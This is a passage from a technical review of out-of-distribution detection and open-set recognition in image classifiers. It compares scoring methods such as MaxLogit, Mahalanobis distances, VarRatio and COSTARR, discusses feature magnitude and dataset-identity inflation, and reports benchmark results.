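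GHOST doesn't depend on whether unknown inputs produce smaller or larger features, but it performed poorly on small images. At a threshold that accepted 1% of the unknown images in CIFAR+50, it accepted and correctly classified only 11.6% of the known ones, compared with 61.1% for MaxLogit. At the same 1% rate on P3, GHOST scored higher, at 20.1% to MaxLogit's 14.6%.

The next table shows how training and postprocessing interact on P3, where the sample unknowns are very similar to the known classes. The values are AUOSCR in percent.

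| Training | MSP | MaxLogit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.1 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Reciprocal points | 78.4 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| K+1 classes | 77.8 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 77.7 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Objectosphere | 78.1 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

PostMax was the best of the four scores after the first three kinds of training and the worst after Objectosphere. GHOST was less affected by Objectosphere, perhaps because it compares each image with its own class, even when that class's features have shrunk.

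Closed-set accuracy on P3 fell slightly, from 85.7% after ordinary training to 84.6% with Outlier Exposure and 84.9% with Objectosphere. But Van den Bergh and colleagues argue that the harm falls on a few classes. With these two methods, differences in average magnitude accounted for up to 38% of the variation between classes in the share of images accepted and named correctly. On P1, where the sample unknowns are easy to tell apart from the known classes, the figure was often below 10%.

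On the small tests, the same two methods had performed very well. With MSP on CIFAR+50, all three kinds of training with sample unknowns raised AUOSCR from 90.4% to about 96%. Earlier research had blamed Outlier Exposure's poor results at larger scale on the choice of sample unknowns. Van den Bergh and colleagues argue that the training objective must matter too, because the K+1-class classifier used the same images and didn't deteriorate in the same way.

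They recommend the K+1-class classifier with PostMax or GHOST. Its best AUOSCR beat the best result after ordinary training by 1.1 points on P1, 3.1 on P2 and 0.8 on P3. With a threshold fixed in advance, the case is less clear:

| Test | Best OOSA, ordinary training | Best OOSA, K+1 classes | OOSA, K+1 classes with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 79.0 |
| P2 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 65.2 |
| P3 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 70.7 |

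On P2, the K+1-class classifier did slightly worse than ordinary training. With MSP, it had the lowest OOSA of the five training methods on all three tests. Its low OOSA on P3 was probably due to the threshold, because the AUROC there was 86.5%, about the same as after ordinary training. Adding PostMax to a K+1-class classifier on P3 raised OOSA by 8.7 points, but most of that gain therefore makes up for the low starting score.

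Swin-B, a vision transformer also trained from scratch, gave a similar ranking on P2. The K+1-class classifier again did best with scores that take magnitude into account.

### What might decide the direction

The results of van den Bergh and colleagues conflict with the PostMax finding, although Manuel Günther co-authored both papers. The networks differ in several ways, and none of these studies changes one factor while holding the others fixed.

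Cruz and colleagues suggest that random features are less likely to combine into a strong response when there are few classes. With many classes, they suppose, a large number of small features can add up and activate one. P1 to P3 don't refute this, because each uses only a fraction of ImageNet's classes. But another result in the same supplement makes the explanation less convincing. On Hiera-H with Textures, PostMax worked equally well when they divided by the largest feature instead of the vector's length. Many small features would increase the length without changing the largest feature, so at least some individual features were probably larger too.

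Another possible explanation is normalisation before the last layer. Unlike ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and many vision transformers rescale the feature vector to a standard length just before classification, then multiply each feature by a learned factor. For example, the vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) have equal length, but learned factors of (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5) would make the second three times as long as the first. In such a network, magnitude depends on which features are active, so unknown images could have longer vectors without a stronger overall response. This explanation is untested, but measuring the magnitudes before and after the learned factors are applied would be an easy way to check it.

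Pretraining is a third difference. ViT-H first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which may have given it features for details that aren't needed to recognize any ImageNet class. An unknown object could activate those features strongly. Nobody has tested this either, and it can't fully explain PostMax's success, because PostMax also beat MaxLogit on ConvNeXt-L, which had no such pretraining.

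How similar the unknown classes are to the known ones seems to matter less for whether their features are larger or smaller. In the ViT-H example, the five unknown sets ranged from textures to close relatives of the known classes, and all had larger magnitudes than the known images.

### Magnitude as evidence for the two hypotheses

Shorter feature vectors for unknown images fit the familiarity hypothesis, but longer ones don't refute it, because the hypothesis concerns the features that contribute to a logit. If the unlisted animal with tail filaments and a sand case had body features half as strong, its feature vector would be F = (1.3, 1.15, 3, 2.5). The vector's magnitude would be 4.27, compared with 3.61 for the average beetle, but the animal's beetle logit would still fall to 2.3, half the average, because its body would no longer look much like a beetle's.

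The ViT-H example supports the attenuation hypothesis more. If we ignore the bias, PostMax's ratio is proportional to the cosine of the angle between F and the class's weight vector, so the average cosine for the unknown images was 56% to 70% of that for the known ones. Since the logits were about equal, nearly all the extra length must have been perpendicular to the weight vector, where it can't affect the logit.

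Small weights would produce this pattern, but so would large weights whose effects cancel, as in the null-space example. The hypothesis also claims that large features overwhelm small weights. That does not explain false acceptances well in networks such as those of van den Bergh and colleagues, where unknown images tend to have smaller features.

Rabinowitz and colleagues' advice to use F doesn't depend on whether unknown inputs produce smaller or larger features, because COSTARR's similarity measures only the direction of a feature vector, and a short vector can still point in an unusual direction.

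## Whether novelty information in the features carries over to new unknowns

The advice to use F is useful only if F contains evidence of novelty that a detector can use on unknown classes it wasn't trained on. Garrepalli found such evidence with an oracle, but the oracle was trained on labelled pictures of the same unknown classes. Dietterich and Guyer suspected that F contains little evidence of novelty, partly because a standard measure of distance in feature space had performed so badly in their tests.

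### The Mahalanobis distance

To set up this measure, an engineer averages the feature vectors of each known class c to get μ_c. The engineer then estimates one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes together, from the way training images scatter around their own class averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to class c is

d_c = (F − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (F − μ_c)

The rejection score is the smallest of these distances, and a large value suggests an unknown class.

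If the features are uncorrelated, d_c is the sum of the squared deviations from the class average, each divided by the variance of its feature. In the beetle example, the tail-filament feature is 3 for the unlisted animal and 0.2 for the average beetle. If the standard deviation among beetles is 0.2 and d_c used only the beetles' variance, this feature would add (2.8/0.2)², or 196, to the distance from the beetle class. But all classes share Σ. If the standard deviation among mayflies is 1 and there are as many mayfly pictures as beetle pictures, the shared variance is (0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.52, and the feature adds only about 15.

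This is why Dietterich and Guyer expected MaxLogit, with its separate weights for each class, to do better. These are the AUROC values from their 2022 comparison:

| Known and unknown classes | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 easy | 0.818 | 0.635 |
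| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 hard | 0.732 | 0.515 |

On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the distance did worse than chance, so unknown images tended to lie closer to the known class averages than known images did. Training on 80 extra CIFAR-100 classes helped the distance much less than it helped MaxLogit. Dietterich and Guyer found this unsurprising, because unknown images still activated the features weakly.

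### Distances between normalised features

On larger networks, however, the Mahalanobis distance did better than MaxLogit on average. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet networks on five sets of unknown images, with thresholds set to accept 95% of known images. MaxLogit accepted an average of 49.0% of the unknown images, and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 42.5%. When the authors divided each feature vector by its length before computing the averages, covariance and distance, the Mahalanobis figure fell to 34.9%. The change helped on 41 of the 44 networks.

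They trace the problem to the Gaussian model behind the distance. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, nearly all its feature vectors would have about the same length, close to the square root of tr(Σ) + ‖μ_c‖². In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got small distances and were accepted as known, even when they were unknown. On NINCO, SwinV2-B accepted 58.2% of the unknown images with the original distance and 31.3% after normalisation, while MaxLogit accepted 38.6%.

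The same mechanism might explain Dietterich and Guyer's poor results in 2022, since unknown images had shorter feature vectors in small networks like theirs. Repeating their tests with normalised features would show whether it does.

Müller and Hein argue that normalisation works because it brings the features closer to the Gaussian model. However, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the same kind of Gaussian model for a ResNet-50 and moved its covariance matrix step by step toward the identity matrix, which treats all features alike. Detection improved throughout, even though the model described the known images less and less well. A better description of the known classes evidently doesn't guarantee a better detector, and normalisation may help mainly by removing the effect of the feature vectors' length.

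Many of the 44 networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the hard ImageNet unknowns come, so their training data included some of the "unknown" classes. This can't account for the whole improvement, because ConvNeXt-B, which was trained only on the usual 1,000 classes, also improved. It accepted 70.2% of unknown images with MaxLogit, 54.2% with the original distance and 44.6% with the normalised one.

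The advantage is less certain for unknown classes that resemble known ones. With SwinV2-B, the normalised distance accepted 62.0% of the hard ImageNet unknowns, against 52.6% for MaxLogit. Contamination makes results on that set difficult to interpret, but MaxLogit also did better in a later comparison on six CIFAR-100 networks. With CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet as the unknown images, the AUROC was 78.6% for MaxLogit and 75.4% for the normalised distance.

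The distance formula squares each deviation, so a missing feature raises the distance just as an extra one does. An animal with no beetle features, for example, lies far from the beetle average. Distances can therefore work well even if the detector has found nothing new in the image. The results since 2022 contradict the view that distances in F fail, but they don't refute the familiarity hypothesis.

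### Vendi Novelty Scores

A more recent method, from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), measures how much a new image would add to the diversity of a known class. It uses the Vendi Score, which measures the diversity of a set of vectors. The score equals 1 if all the vectors point the same way and n if there are n vectors at right angles to one another. The novelty score for class c is the change in the logarithm of the Vendi Score when the new image joins the class's training images.

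Computing this exactly for every class would be slow, so they reduce each class to its main direction u_c and the share λ_c of the total squared length that lies along it. With N_c training images in the class, the novelty is approximately

Δ_c = log λ_c² − log [(N_c²λ_c² + 2N_cλ_cα_c + 1) / (N_c + 1)²]

where α_c is the squared cosine of the angle between F and u_c. A smaller α_c gives a higher novelty. Despite the language of diversity, the score for each class therefore depends on one angle, much like a COSTARR similarity computed from F alone. The method then adds up the novelty over the most probable classes, giving more weight to those with higher probabilities, and in some configurations subtracts a similar term for the training set as a whole.

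The new score's AUROC on ImageNet, averaged over ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, was 88.5%, compared with 86.8% for a variant of the normalised Mahalanobis distance and 81.7% for MSP. On a small ResNet, it was 93.1% against 89.8% for MSP with CIFAR-10 as the known set, and 82.3% against 78.6% with CIFAR-100 as the known set. There was almost no improvement over MSP in one of the harder tests, with CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 unknown, where the new score reached 78.7% and MSP 78.5%.

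The method uses class probabilities as well as F, so these results don't isolate F's contribution. When Pasarkar and Dieng gave the Mahalanobis variant the same probability weights, it scored 88.4% on ViT-B/16, compared with 87.5% for their own method. They chose their method's three settings using images of random noise, so no real unknown images influenced that choice. The method's performance is therefore evidence that some of the information in F, combined with the class probabilities, carries over to new unknown sets.

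### Recognising a dataset instead of novelty

An oracle trained on unknown images usually does far better than any of these scores, which suggests that a better detector could find much more evidence of novelty in F. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested that inference. Researchers normally train the oracle on half of an unknown dataset and test it on the other half. The oracle then can't pass by memorising individual images, but it can still pass by learning to recognise the dataset. If the unknown images are all plants, as in the iNaturalist set, an oracle that detects leaves will pass the test but miss an unknown fish.

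Lee and Kang therefore trained the detector in two ways and tested it on the same images each time. In one procedure, they trained it on half of an unknown dataset and tested it on the other half. In the other, they trained it only on images from the remaining unknown datasets. They call the difference in AUROC the inflation. They measured it on 11 pretrained ImageNet networks with five unknown datasets, and on six network designs, each trained three times on CIFAR-100, with six unknown datasets.

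They also needed a good score that had never been fitted to unknown images, to see what the fitting added. Their VarRatio starts from the normalised Mahalanobis distances to all the classes:

VarRatio = log(min_c d_c) − log(Var_c d_c)

A high VarRatio suggests an unknown class. Suppose an image's squared distances to stoneflies, mayflies and beetles are 2, 10 and 12. The smallest is 2 and the variance is 18.7, so VarRatio is −2.2. Another image has squared distances of 7, 9 and 11. It is far from all three classes by similar amounts, so the variance is only 2.7 and VarRatio is 1.0.

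VarRatio has no constants to tune. It beat the normalised Mahalanobis distance on 16 of the 17 networks, and its average AUROC on ImageNet was 8 points above MaxLogit's. Like COSTARR, it combines two sources of information, in this case the variance of the distances and the smallest distance. The squared length of the rescaled feature vector is common to all the distances, so their variance is just the variance of linear class scores that resemble logits. The smallest distance also reflects parts of F that those scores miss.

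The table gives the average AUROC in percent for VarRatio and for detectors fitted to known and unknown images. The 13 summary measurements include the distance to the nearest class, the energy score and the gap between the two largest logits. The whitened features are normalised feature vectors, rescaled with Σ to have equal spread in every direction.

| Detector | ImageNet, tested set included | ImageNet, tested set held out | CIFAR-100, tested set included | CIFAR-100, tested set held out |
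|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no fitting | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| Linear fit, 13 measurements | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network, 13 measurements | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear fit, whitened features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| Neural network, whitened features | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on whitened features seemed to add 9.8 points to VarRatio, but the gain fell to 2.5 points when the tested dataset was excluded from the fit. On CIFAR-100, the same exclusion turned an apparent gain of 13.7 points into a loss of 6.1.

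The loss is larger at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. On ImageNet, the linear fit accepted 5.0% of the unknown images from a dataset it had trained on and 35.3% from a new one. On CIFAR-100, it accepted 26.2% and 79.8%, compared with 72.7% for VarRatio.

The hard ImageNet unknowns offer a separate check because about 42% of them show known classes. A detector that treats those images like any other known images can't have an AUROC much above 79%. The linear fit averaged 98.91% over five sets, so it must have scored at least 94.5% on each of them. Unless the version that Lee and Kang used is much cleaner, the fit must have rejected many pictures of known classes, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise the dataset.

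The fit on whitened features also lost more on the hard set when it was held out than on any other set, 15.1 points compared with 7.6 on NINCO and 2.8 on OpenImage-O. The hard set supplied 55.6% of the unknown images, so holding it out also removed more training data than holding out any other set. Still, a large loss on the classes closest to the known ones is a concern for open-set recognition.

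### Two controls for class identity

Ordinary overfitting, in which a detector has too many adjustable parameters, doesn't explain the inflation. Lee and Kang kept the same 13 measurements but increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The inflation rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the AUROC on held-out datasets barely changed.

They propose that the problem is class identity, information about which known class an image lies near. They tested this by giving a linear fit the distances to all the classes, either in a fixed class order or sorted from smallest to largest. Both versions also included the squared length of the whitened feature vector. Sorting keeps the numbers but hides which class each belongs to. For example, the distances 7, 9 and 11 to stoneflies, mayflies and beetles look the same after sorting as the distances 11, 7 and 9. Without sorting, a fit can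 learn that the unknown images it has seen tend to lie near stoneflies, which doesn't help if the next unknown dataset lies near mayflies.

Unsorted distances produced more inflation on all 17 networks, averaging 8.3 points against 3.1 on ImageNet and 16.8 against 6.8 on CIFAR-100. On held-out CIFAR-100 unknowns, sorted distances gave the better detector, at 80.0% against 76.1%. On ImageNet, unsorted distances did better by 1.2 points, but choosing the strength of the penalty on large weights another way reversed this. Class identity can sometimes help detect new unknowns, but much less than it appears to.

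The other control compared the 13 measurements, which don't reveal class identity, with 13 random directions in the whitened feature space, which can. Both fits had 13 parameters. On ImageNet, the inflation was 1.9 points for the measurements and 10.9 for the random directions. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.8 and 20.4. The random directions made poor detectors, which might have increased their inflation, but a large difference also appeared between two detectors with similar performance. On CIFAR-100, a linear fit to four random combinations of the sorted distances and another to all the unsorted distances did almost equally well on held-out unknowns, yet the inflation was 4.1 points for the sorted distances and 16.8 for the unsorted ones.

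### The geometry of the gap

Lee and Kang explain the size of the gap with a formula. Let Δ_t be the vector from the average known image to the average image of unknown dataset t, measured in units of the ordinary spread. The best linear detector for that dataset looks along Δ_t and separates the two averages by its length. If the detector has trained on other datasets, it looks along their average displacement instead, at an angle θ_t to Δ_t. It then captures only the part of Δ_t in that direction, so the separation falls by

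‖Δ_t‖ · (1 − cos θ_t)

For example, if the displacement has length 3 and the angle is 60 degrees, a detector fitted to this dataset achieves a separation of 3, and one fitted to the others achieves 1.5. The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hid class identity but 0.42 for inputs that revealed it, so less than half of the separation typically carried over when the inputs revealed class identity. The formula matched the measured gaps closely across 274 combinations of network and input, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

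The angle depends partly on how many unknown datasets the detector was trained on. With unsorted distances on ImageNet, the AUROC for a new dataset rose from 84.8% after training on one other dataset to 90.1% after training on four. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 67.0% with one to 76.1% with five. Both AUROCs were still rising at the largest number of training datasets available, so training on a much more varied collection might improve them further.

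Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they based the Mahalanobis distance on only the strongest directions of variation in F, computed from known and unknown images together. Tuning the number of directions to a particular unknown set raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average over four ImageNet networks. But for a small vision transformer, the directions that helped detect one set of new classes worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist images.

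They saw the same limit when they trained a network with an "unknown" class. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the unknown examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unknown but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This is an extreme case because there were only two known classes, but it shows how much success can depend on which unknown examples are used in training.

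### Implications for the two hypotheses

These experiments suggest that F contains a lot of information that separates any particular set of unknown images from the known ones, but far less that separates unknown images in general from the known ones. Lee and Kang don't discuss either hypothesis, but this difference is relevant to both.

Some of the novelty information in the features carries over to new unknowns, which supports the attenuation hypothesis. The held-out linear fit on whitened features beat VarRatio on all 11 ImageNet networks. VarRatio and the normalised Mahalanobis distance, which were fitted without any unknown images, beat MaxLogit by wide margins on ImageNet. A detector that uses F can therefore improve on one that uses only the largest logit.

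But the margin by which an oracle like Garrepalli's outperforms MaxLogit is a poor estimate of how much improvement is possible. None of the new experiments isolates the effect of small weights either, so a transferable signal in F could come from directions that don't affect any logit.

The kind of information that transferred best gives the familiarity hypothesis some support. Sorted distances and VarRatio measure how close an image is to known classes, regardless of which ones, and a lack of closeness is easy to describe as a lack of familiarity. But the extra 2.5 points on ImageNet show that such a summary leaves out something useful. It is unclear from this result whether the missing information concerns weak familiar features or unexpected ones.

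Lee and Kang didn't test COSTARR, and their main criticism doesn't apply to it directly. COSTARR computes its class averages from known images and uses unknown images only to choose the threshold, so its score can't adapt to a particular unknown dataset. It also applies the same rule to every class, so renaming the classes wouldn't change any score. In this respect, COSTARR is closer to the sorted distances than to the unsorted ones.

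A badly placed threshold can do harm, as it did to PostMax, even though the threshold is a single number. Lee and Kang found almost no inflation when they tuned one constant on the validation dataset that the benchmark recommends, but their constant set the balance between two parts of a score, and they measured its effect by AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold.

A stricter test for open-set recognition would train the detector on some unknown classes from a single collection of photographs and test it on other unknown classes from the same collection. Lee and Kang's unknown datasets differ in style as well as in their classes, so their inflation combines the effects of both. If the gap remained when the camera and picture style stayed the same, the detector would have learned to recognise particular classes, not just particular collections.

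### Information lost before the last layer

COSTARR and the attenuation hypothesis both concern what happens to F at the last layer, but Li and colleagues argue, as Dietterich and Guyer suspected, that much of the useful information may never reach F. They trained a small ResNet on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. The network could distinguish cats from trucks without learning anything that distinguishes cats from dogs, and changing the last layer's weights would not recover that information.

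*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), gives the general rule that F can't contain more information than the image does about whether the input is unknown, because the network computes F from the image alone. Mondal and colleagues point out that although a network can lose some of this information, it also discards variation unrelated to novelty, which would otherwise cause false alarms. They also find that the best way to reshape the features depends on the distribution assumed for the unknown inputs, which fits the evidence that no single direction in F works for every unknown set.

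To estimate how much novelty information larger networks lose, Li and colleagues trained a linear oracle to separate known from unknown feature vectors and treated its remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes outside the standard 1,000, the error was still above 5% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on images from the internet. The error fell slowly as network size increased.

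"Irreducible" is too strong, because a nonlinear detector might separate vectors that a linear one can't. The estimate may also be too optimistic, since the oracle was trained and tested on the same unknown dataset and could have learned to recognise it. An error of 5% for such an oracle is only weak evidence of how well a detector could do on a new dataset.

Li and colleagues conclude that detection with an ordinary classifier is misconceived, and that combining features with logits doesn't fix it. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to MSP helped some of their networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. They didn't normalise the features for this combined score, so newer combinations may do better. Their argument shows that nothing guarantees a useful F, but not that F is useless in practice. VarRatio's average AUROC of 89% on ImageNet, without any fitting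 to unknown images, is hard to reconcile with F being useless.

The number of known classes probably matters a great deal. A network can separate three classes without learning most of what distinguishes a dog, but it has to learn much more of this to separate a thousand classes that include many breeds of dog. Garrepalli's results with six and 80 known classes also suggest that the number matters. For a classifier with few classes, training on additional ones may therefore improve detection more than any postprocessor could.

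## Whether the results hold for other known classes, training methods and text

All the image results for COSTARR use the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes. Three broader comparisons vary the known classes, the networks and the training. None tests COSTARR, but two include several other scores that use F, so they can show whether such scores usually beat scores based on logits.

### Four sets of known classes

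Many early papers on OOD detection chose their own datasets, and some tuned their methods on the same images they used for testing. The *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) standardises the training, tuning and test images for four sets of known classes, which are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. It uses separate unknown images for tuning and testing.

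The benchmark also divides the unknown test images into near and far sets. When the known classes come from one CIFAR set, the near unknowns are the other CIFAR set and TinyImageNet, and the far unknowns are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For both ImageNet sets, the near unknowns are NINCO and the hard ImageNet classes of Vaze and colleagues, and the far unknowns are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

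Zhang and colleagues tested 20 postprocessors and about as many training methods. They used a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet and a ResNet-18, trained three times, for each of the other sets. Comparing two of the postprocessors, ViM and the energy score, gives a fairly direct test of what F adds, because ViM adds a residual computed from F to the energy score. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

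| Known classes | Energy, near | ViM, near | Energy, far | ViM, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.9 | 75.0 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 82.5 | 78.7 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 75.9 | 72.1 | 89.5 | 92.7 |

The residual improved detection of far unknowns on all four sets, but on three of them it worsened detection by 4 to 6 points for near unknowns, which matter more for open-set recognition.

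Another score based on F gave nearly the opposite result. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts an image's distance to the training set as a whole from its distance to the nearest class. It beat energy on near unknowns for three of the four sets, though by less than 0.1 points on the 200-class subset. It lost to energy on far unknowns for both ImageNet sets. On near unknowns for the 1,000-class ImageNet set, its AUROC was 77.0%, compared with 55.4% for the original Mahalanobis distance. Both distances use the same features, so a poor result from one feature-based score is weak evidence that F lacks useful information.

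No postprocessor was best in every test. ASH, which discards most of the activations in a late layer and computes the energy score from the rest, came first on the full ImageNet, with 78.2% for near unknowns and 95.7% for far ones. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 75.3% and 78.5%, well below MSP. A nearest-neighbour distance in F was the best postprocessor for near unknowns on CIFAR-10, at 90.6%, 15 points above ASH, but it reached only 71.1% on ImageNet, 7 points below ASH. Van den Bergh and colleagues likewise found that results on small images didn't predict those on ImageNet.

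The ranking also depended on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues repeated some of the ImageNet tests with two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. ASH did much worse on them than on the ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. The transformers had a closed-set accuracy of about 81%, against 76% for the ResNet-50, but were not clearly better at detecting unknown images. So the strong link between accuracy and detection that Vaze and colleagues found among ResNets may not help in choosing between families of networks.

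For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues labelled each unknown set near or far according to how well existing detectors did on it, not by comparing the classes. So "near" partly means "hard for current methods", and contamination probably makes the hard ImageNet classes look harder than they are.

### Known objects in unfamiliar conditions

The benchmark has a second version that adds altered images of known classes, including blurred photographs and drawings. An open-set system should accept these images if it can identify their class.

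Most detectors did much worse on this version. On ImageNet with near unknowns, the AUROC of MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and many other methods also lost more than 10 points. The detectors evidently gave low scores to many known objects because the pictures looked unusual. Some of those low scores may have been useful, because rejecting an image is better than naming it wrongly, and the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%. Unlike AUOSCR, AUROC doesn't distinguish low scores for images the classifier would name wrongly from low scores for images it would name correctly.

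The same problem affects how to interpret the second comparison. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang and colleagues tested methods from both fields on shared benchmarks. They recommend MaxLogit and energy over MSP because these two scores respond to feature magnitude. Part of their evidence comes from a ResNet-50 on larger images, where they tested changes of class separately from changes in image style or quality. The values are AUROC in percent, with a slash between the values for easy and hard unknown classes.

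| Test | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes | 80.2 / 75.0 | 80.3 / 75.1 | 79.8 / 75.0 |
| New bird species | 88.1 / 79.4 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 88.8 / 79.1 |
| Known classes in artistic renditions | 80.5 | 86.7 | 87.0 |

The three scores were almost equal for new classes, and the results for cars and aircraft were just as close. MaxLogit and energy had a clear advantage only in flagging artistic renditions of known classes. The recommendation is therefore sound for OOD detection, but the results on these networks give little reason to prefer MaxLogit for open-set recognition.

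Wang and colleagues also used a measure that takes the labels into account. It counts an image as handled correctly if the system accepts it with the right label or rejects it when the label would have been wrong, and averages the result over many thresholds. MSP scored 0.661, slightly above MaxLogit at 0.658 and energy at 0.655.

MaxLogit had an advantage over MSP on small images. With a ResNet-18 and ordinary training, the average AUROC over four open-set tests was 88.9% for MSP and 90.3% for both MaxLogit and energy. Three of the tests used splits involving the CIFAR datasets, and the fourth used a split of TinyImageNet. With all of CIFAR-10 as the known set and six other datasets as unknowns, the averages were 93.4% for MSP, 94.4% for MaxLogit and 94.5% for energy.

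This comparison provides little evidence about F because nearly all its scores are based on logits. One exception is SHE, which compares an image's features with those of training images from each class. When Wang and colleagues combined SHE with MaxLogit, the open-set average fell from 90.3% to 77.6%, a drop they don't explain.

They also looked at earlier layers, which neither hypothesis covers. In a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, images of the other six classes produced nearly the same peak activations as known images in the early layers and differed only in later layers. Images of house numbers differed strongly from known images in the early layers, but the difference shrank in later ones. This suggests that F is a reasonable place to look for new kinds of object, but that evidence of an unusual kind of picture may be weaker there.

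### Training can reverse the ranking

Wang and colleagues also trained the ResNet-18 with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck, for example, has the label "70% cat, 30% truck". These are the average AUROC values in percent with CIFAR-10 as the known set:

| Training and test | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, other datasets | 93.4 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
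| Mixup, other datasets | 87.8 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| Ordinary, open-set splits | 88.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Mixup, open-set splits | 89.1 | 90.7 | 90.6 |

Mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 95.8%. On the other datasets, however, MaxLogit lost almost 8 points and energy lost 11, while MSP went from the worst of the three scores to the best. Wang and colleagues suggest that spreading confidence over two labels lowers the largest activations. But the open-set results hardly changed, and MaxLogit stayed ahead there, so any such effect must depend on the kind of unknown image.

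Changing the training can also matter more than changing the score. In OpenOOD's ImageNet tests with near unknowns, replacing MSP with ASH raised AUROC by 2.2 points. Training with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each image, raised ASH's AUROC by another 4.0 points to 82.2%, the highest figure for near unknowns on the full ImageNet. But augmentation doesn't always help. On the 200-class subset, a variant of Mixup raised MSP's AUROC by 0.8 points and lowered ASH's by 3.0.

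The results of Outlier Exposure, which trains on sample unknowns, depended even more on the data. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, it raised the average AUROC of MSP on other datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%. But for easy unknown bird species, it lowered the AUROC of MaxLogit from 88.3% to 79.2% when the sample unknowns were scenes, and to 75.2% when they were a large collection of web photographs. Wang and colleagues found that the method worked better when the sample unknowns were closer to the test unknowns in feature space. This fits Lee and Kang's finding that detectors trained on unknown images often learn to recognise particular datasets.

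### How the features of each class are arranged

In the third comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried to predict which scores would work on a given network. They tested 22 scores with four sets of known classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 20 broad families of CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet. The unknown images included scenes, house numbers and textures.

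They trained an older convolutional network, VGG-13, in three ways. One used the ordinary objective and an added output that estimates confidence, and the other two made confidence part of the objective itself. They also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. For each known set, they sorted the unknown datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. They then used rank tests to find the groups of top scores that they couldn't statistically separate. These are the scores that appeared most consistently in the top groups:

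| Unknown images | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, MaxLogit, NNGuide | No consistent winner |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual length, ViM |

CTM, the cosine similarity between F and the class averages, is the most relevant of these to COSTARR because it is very close to the COSTARR variant that uses F alone. The fDBD score uses the distance from F to the boundaries between classes, and kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how poorly a compressed description of the training features reproduces F.

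On VGG-13, the logit-based scores did best when the unknown images were close to the known ones, and similarity in F became more competitive as the distance grew. Adding ViM's residual to the energy score showed a similar pattern in OpenOOD. COSTARR's lead over MaxLogit on NINCO goes against this pattern. It might come from the newer networks or from combining the similarity with the logit. Testing COSTARR on the networks in this comparison would help distinguish these explanations.

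NNGuide's high ranking also did not hold across experiments. It was often among the best scores on VGG-13, but it had a lower OOSA than MSP in all of Rabinowitz and colleagues' main ImageNet tests.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect the ranking to neural collapse. CTM did best on networks whose features formed tight clusters closely aligned with the class weights, while reconstruction-based scores did better where collapse was weaker. The fine-tuned transformers showed only weak collapse.

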